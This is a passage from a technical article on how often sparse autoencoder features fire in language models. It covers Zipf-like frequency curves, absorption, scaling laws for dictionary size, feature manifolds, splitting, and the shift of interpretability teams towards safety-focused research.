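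*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tries to separate real from spurious latents in Pythia-70M, where the true features are unknown. It compares each latent with a "knockoff" copy. The copies correlate with one another much as the original latents do, but have no link to the labels in a classification task. A latent passes if it is clearly more useful than its copy for predicting the labels. When the task was to predict the sentiment of film reviews, 129 of the 512 latents with the highest average activation passed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for French or computer code could fail this test and still represent a real feature. The test also left out more than 98% of the SAE's 32,768 latents, including most of the rare ones.

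### Absorption and the choice of L0

Some errors do vary with rank, such as feature absorption, which affects features that form a hierarchy. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an accurate SAE would activate both a "dog" latent and a "golden retriever" latent when a text mentions a golden retriever. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "dog" direction to the "golden retriever" latent and leaving the "dog" latent off. If "dog" occurs on 1% of tokens and latents for particular breeds absorb half of these, the "dog" latent fires on only 0.5%. General features tend to be more frequent than the specific features below them, so absorption probably makes the measured curve too flat.

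Another problem is that the choice of L0, which fixes the sum of the firing rates, also changes what the latents represent. If an SAE can use too few latents at once, it may reduce its error by mixing features that often occur together into one latent. That latent's firing rate then need not match the frequency of any of them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, and both changes increase a latent's firing rate relative to its feature's frequency. They knew the true average was 34, but nobody knows the right value for a real language model. Methods like that of Deng and colleagues might eventually help set it.

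Synthetic tests can't show which frequency curve is correct, because their designers have to choose one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a power law with a = 0.5 and justified the general shape partly by citing Ayonrinde's fits to SAE latents. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also tested Zipf frequencies because earlier work had reported heavy-tailed distributions in large models. Good performance on such data shows that SAEs can work when frequencies follow a power law, but using it as evidence that real frequencies do would be circular. It would be more informative to give synthetic features a quite different frequency curve and check whether the SAE's firing rates still look like Zipf's law.

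### Random networks as a control

Another useful control is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. If the SAE latents produced the same frequency curve, the curve would reflect the text or the SAE rather than what the original model had learned. Bricken and colleagues tried a version of this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting SAE's latents responded to a single token, but the researchers could not interpret most of the others.

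Later results were mixed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores for latents do not separate trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. The SAEs from the trained model did better on most measures that use labelled concepts. Those from the untrained model scored higher on one test of how selective the effect on a classifier is when latents are removed, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the untrained model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with.

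*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed the SAE's encoder or decoder at or near random values, instead of randomising the model. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting concepts in only 21 and at editing the model's behaviour in 20. Good performance on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

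None of these studies appears to compare firing-rate curves, but there is reason to expect a Zipf-like curve even from a random network. Different tokens still produce different activations there, and a latent that responds to one token fires as often as that token occurs. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so enough single-token latents would produce an exponent near 1 even if the model had learned nothing. The exponents reported by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard may therefore partly reflect word frequencies, especially in Peter and Søgaard's case, since they studied a layer close to the model's input.

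## What larger dictionaries reveal about rare features

A single SAE can't show the frequencies of features rarer than those it has learned. Comparing SAEs of different sizes may help, because larger dictionaries have room for rarer features. Suppose an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features, one per latent. The rarest feature it learns then has frequency p_N, so measuring how p_N falls as N grows would give the tail of the frequency curve.

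### Searching for known concepts

Templeton and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the final token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent fired on, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

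Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. The SAEs had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents, so this cutoff fell from roughly one token in a million to one in 12 million. The cutoff was similar across the four categories.

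If each alive latent represents one feature, this result means p_N is about 1/N, which is Zipf's law (a = 1). Templeton and colleagues only speculate about this connection. The exponent of 1 roughly agrees with the exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 that Peter and Søgaard fitted to firing rates, and this result covers much rarer features.

By extrapolation, an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about 85 times as many as the largest SAE has. If learning a concept also requires a fixed number of examples, the training data would have to grow in proportion. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold if the same share of latents died. Better training can reduce that share. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré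 la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with about 65% in the largest SAE for Sonnet.

The concept test's word searches miss descriptions that don't use the concept's name, and they overcount words with a second meaning, such as the element "lead". These errors would change the slope only if they affected rare and common concepts differently. The number of alive latents is also uncertain, because a latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never firing in the 10-million-token test sample, even if its firings are independent. Some of the "dead" latents in the largest SAE may therefore actually fire, but rarely.

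Another problem is that the SAEs trained on a mixture of data very similar to Sonnet's own, so concepts that were rare in the SAEs' training data were also rare in the model's. A missing latent could mean that the SAE failed to learn a feature or that Sonnet never had one. The London boroughs provide some evidence that the SAE missed features Sonnet had. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. Still, the model may not need a separate feature for every borough. They point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City.

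### Scaling laws for dictionary size

The concept test depends on a hand-picked list, whereas researchers can measure the reconstruction error of any SAE. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted the error as a function of N and L0, written here as k:

L(N, k) = A(k) · N^(−s(k)) + B(k)

A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

s(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

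L is the squared error as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, the irreducible loss, does not depend on N. With 50 active latents, s is 0.18, so doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 12%. At 16 million latents, the formula gives a total error of 27%, of which 19 percentage points are irreducible.

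Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how such a law could reveal the frequency curve. They treat training as a problem of allocating latents to features. Each latent responds to only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, so the total loss is a sum over features:

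L = Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i)

Here n_i is the number of latents for feature i, and L_i(n_i) is the average loss on that feature when it is present. In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off. When it is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and a smaller sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A second latent brings no benefit. The best SAE therefore gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and its loss is

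L(N) = λ Σ_i p_i + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

The first sum does not depend on N. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent a above 1, the second sum falls as N^(−(a−1)). A language model's loss would fall with its width in the same way if the model simply dropped its rarest features.

On this reading, Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.18 implies a = 1.18. But s varies with L0, from 0.16 with 32 active latents to 0.22 with 128, which would imply a = 1.16 or 1.22. The choice of L0 can't change how often features occur in GPT-4, so at most one of these values can be right. Squared error also gives more weight to features with large activations, so even in the ideal case the exponent describes frequency times mean squared activation.

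Dictionaries with nearly the same loss can also have very different firing rates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe cases in which halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty by less than 1%, but reduced L0, and therefore the area under the measured frequency curve, by 30%.

The irreducible term has more than one possible explanation. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect to need it, but including it substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise that hardly any dictionary could compress. A very long tail of rare features might also look like an irreducible term over a limited range of dictionary sizes, because the loss falls extremely slowly when a is close to 1.

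### Features that absorb many latents

The allocation argument changes if some features vary along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. Days of the week, for example, could correspond to positions around a circle instead of a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that dozens of latents could each cover a short arc, and that the loss fell slightly as they added latents. An SAE might therefore use its extra latents to cover common manifolds more finely instead of finding rare features.

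To study this possibility, they adapted a model of neural scaling by Ari Brill. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents. One more latent for feature i then reduces the total loss by about β p_i n_i^(−β−1). In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature, which gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−a/(1+β))

If β is greater than a−1, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−(a−1)), as before. If β is smaller than a−1, the allocation is so uneven that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The SAE stops finding features at the rank where n_i falls to about 1, so the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/a), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

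For example, with a = 1.5 and β = 0.2, the number of features found grows as N^0.8. For a dictionary with 10⁸ latents, that is about 10^6.4 (2.5 million) times a constant. The constant is about 0.3 because the allocations must add up to 10⁸, so the dictionary would find roughly 740,000 features. The most common feature alone would take about 22 million latents.

A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation with a = 1.5, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath made the most common feature a manifold and kept all the others simple. When β was far below a−1, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

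In this model, the loss exponent is the smaller of β and a−1. Gao and colleagues' value of 0.18 could therefore mean that a is 1.18, or that β is 0.18 and a is anything larger than 1.18.

The concept test is ambiguous in the same way. When manifolds take up most of the latents, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to N^(−(1+β)), whatever the value of a. If β is small, this is close to the 1/N scaling that Zipf's law predicts when each feature has one latent. Even with β = 0.2, the two predictions differ by a factor of only 1.6 between the smallest and largest SAEs for Sonnet. The cutoff that Templeton and colleagues observed therefore fits either a = 1 or a steeper curve with manifolds.

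Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shapes of the manifolds. For the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But real features probably vary in strength, which moves points towards or away from the centre. When the researchers added this variation, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic and think it is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

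They also checked real SAEs for latents with nearly identical directions, which should appear if many latents lie on one low-dimensional manifold. In Gemma Scope SAEs from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such close neighbours. In an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction did, although these may have been accidental duplicates.

Firing rates do not settle the question either. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slopes were 0.74 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with 32,000. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat these as estimates of a−1, but by their own definition the slope of the frequency curve is a. If a were below 1, β could not be smaller than a−1, and manifolds could not take over the dictionary. However, when several latents divide up a frequently occurring manifold, each fires less often than the feature occurs. This flattens the measured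 curve, so a low slope could itself be a sign that manifolds are taking over. Michaud et al. conclude that nobody knows which regime real SAEs are in, because neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of the manifolds are known.

### How geometry changes the exponent

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested the role of shape more broadly. They fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B combined. They also estimated the geometry of each layer's activations, including intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the activations vary locally) and curvature.

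The scaling exponent was high near the input, fell to a low in the middle layers and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model, where it was within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value for GPT-4. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers, and 87% when Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer from the others. They also used geometry to predict the exponent in blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit, and did so more accurately than with any formula based only on depth.

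Curvature matters because an SAE adds up a few straight directions. Such a sum can match a flat surface exactly but leaves an error on a curved one. To separate the effects of curvature and dimension, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature only 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation against 23% for intrinsic dimension.

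The exponents for Gemma are less certain than these percentages suggest. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate an irreducible loss. Leaving this term out makes the exponent look smaller wherever the irreducible loss is high, which is probably why curvature predicts the exponent so well. Larger SAEs also had different training budgets. Zaher and colleagues didn't measure feature frequencies, which may differ between layers along with the geometry. But the artificial manifolds show that geometry can change the exponent by itself, so we can't simply convert a scaling exponent into *a*.

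### Splitting and the choice of units

The argument so far assumes a fixed list of features for a larger dictionary to find, which feature splitting makes doubtful. The 1-million-latent SAE for Sonnet had a latent for San Francisco. The 4-million-latent SAE had two more specific latents in its place, and the largest SAE had eleven. Not all new latents come from splitting. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

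Splitting adds rare latents to the frequency curve even when the SAE represents no new subject. If a San Francisco latent split into eleven, with its occurrences divided equally among them, each would fire one-eleventh as often as the original. A researcher looking only at firing rates could not distinguish them from latents for eleven newly discovered rare features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some added new information, while others could replace similar latents already there. They then trained further SAEs on the latents' directions and found that many latents broke down into more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each mention of Einstein could therefore count as one occurrence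 of a rare feature or as three occurrences of common ones, and the two ways of counting give different frequency curves.

The level of detail may also depend on the model. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes image models trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small models, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger models had neurons for specific kinds. Cammarata argues that networks short of space group related things together instead of storing unrelated features in superposition. If so, a smaller model may have coarser features, whereas the toy model would predict that some features are missing. The smaller model's frequency curve would then summarize the larger model's curve rather than match the top part of it.

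### Features too rare to find

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter". Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic suggested in 2024 that it might include a huge number of very rare features. If a model had a billion features and an SAE found the 12 million most common, the rest would account for about 21% of all feature occurrences with a = 1, but 0.02% with a = 1.5.

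Rare features are unlikely to explain everything that SAEs fail to reconstruct. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark isolated a nonlinear part of the error in the middle layers of Gemma 2. Zaher and colleagues note that this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a tenfold range of dictionary sizes. If it came from rare features, it should have shrunk as the dictionary grew, unless the features were too rare for even the largest SAE to learn. Curved manifolds could also explain it.

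The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team described this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.
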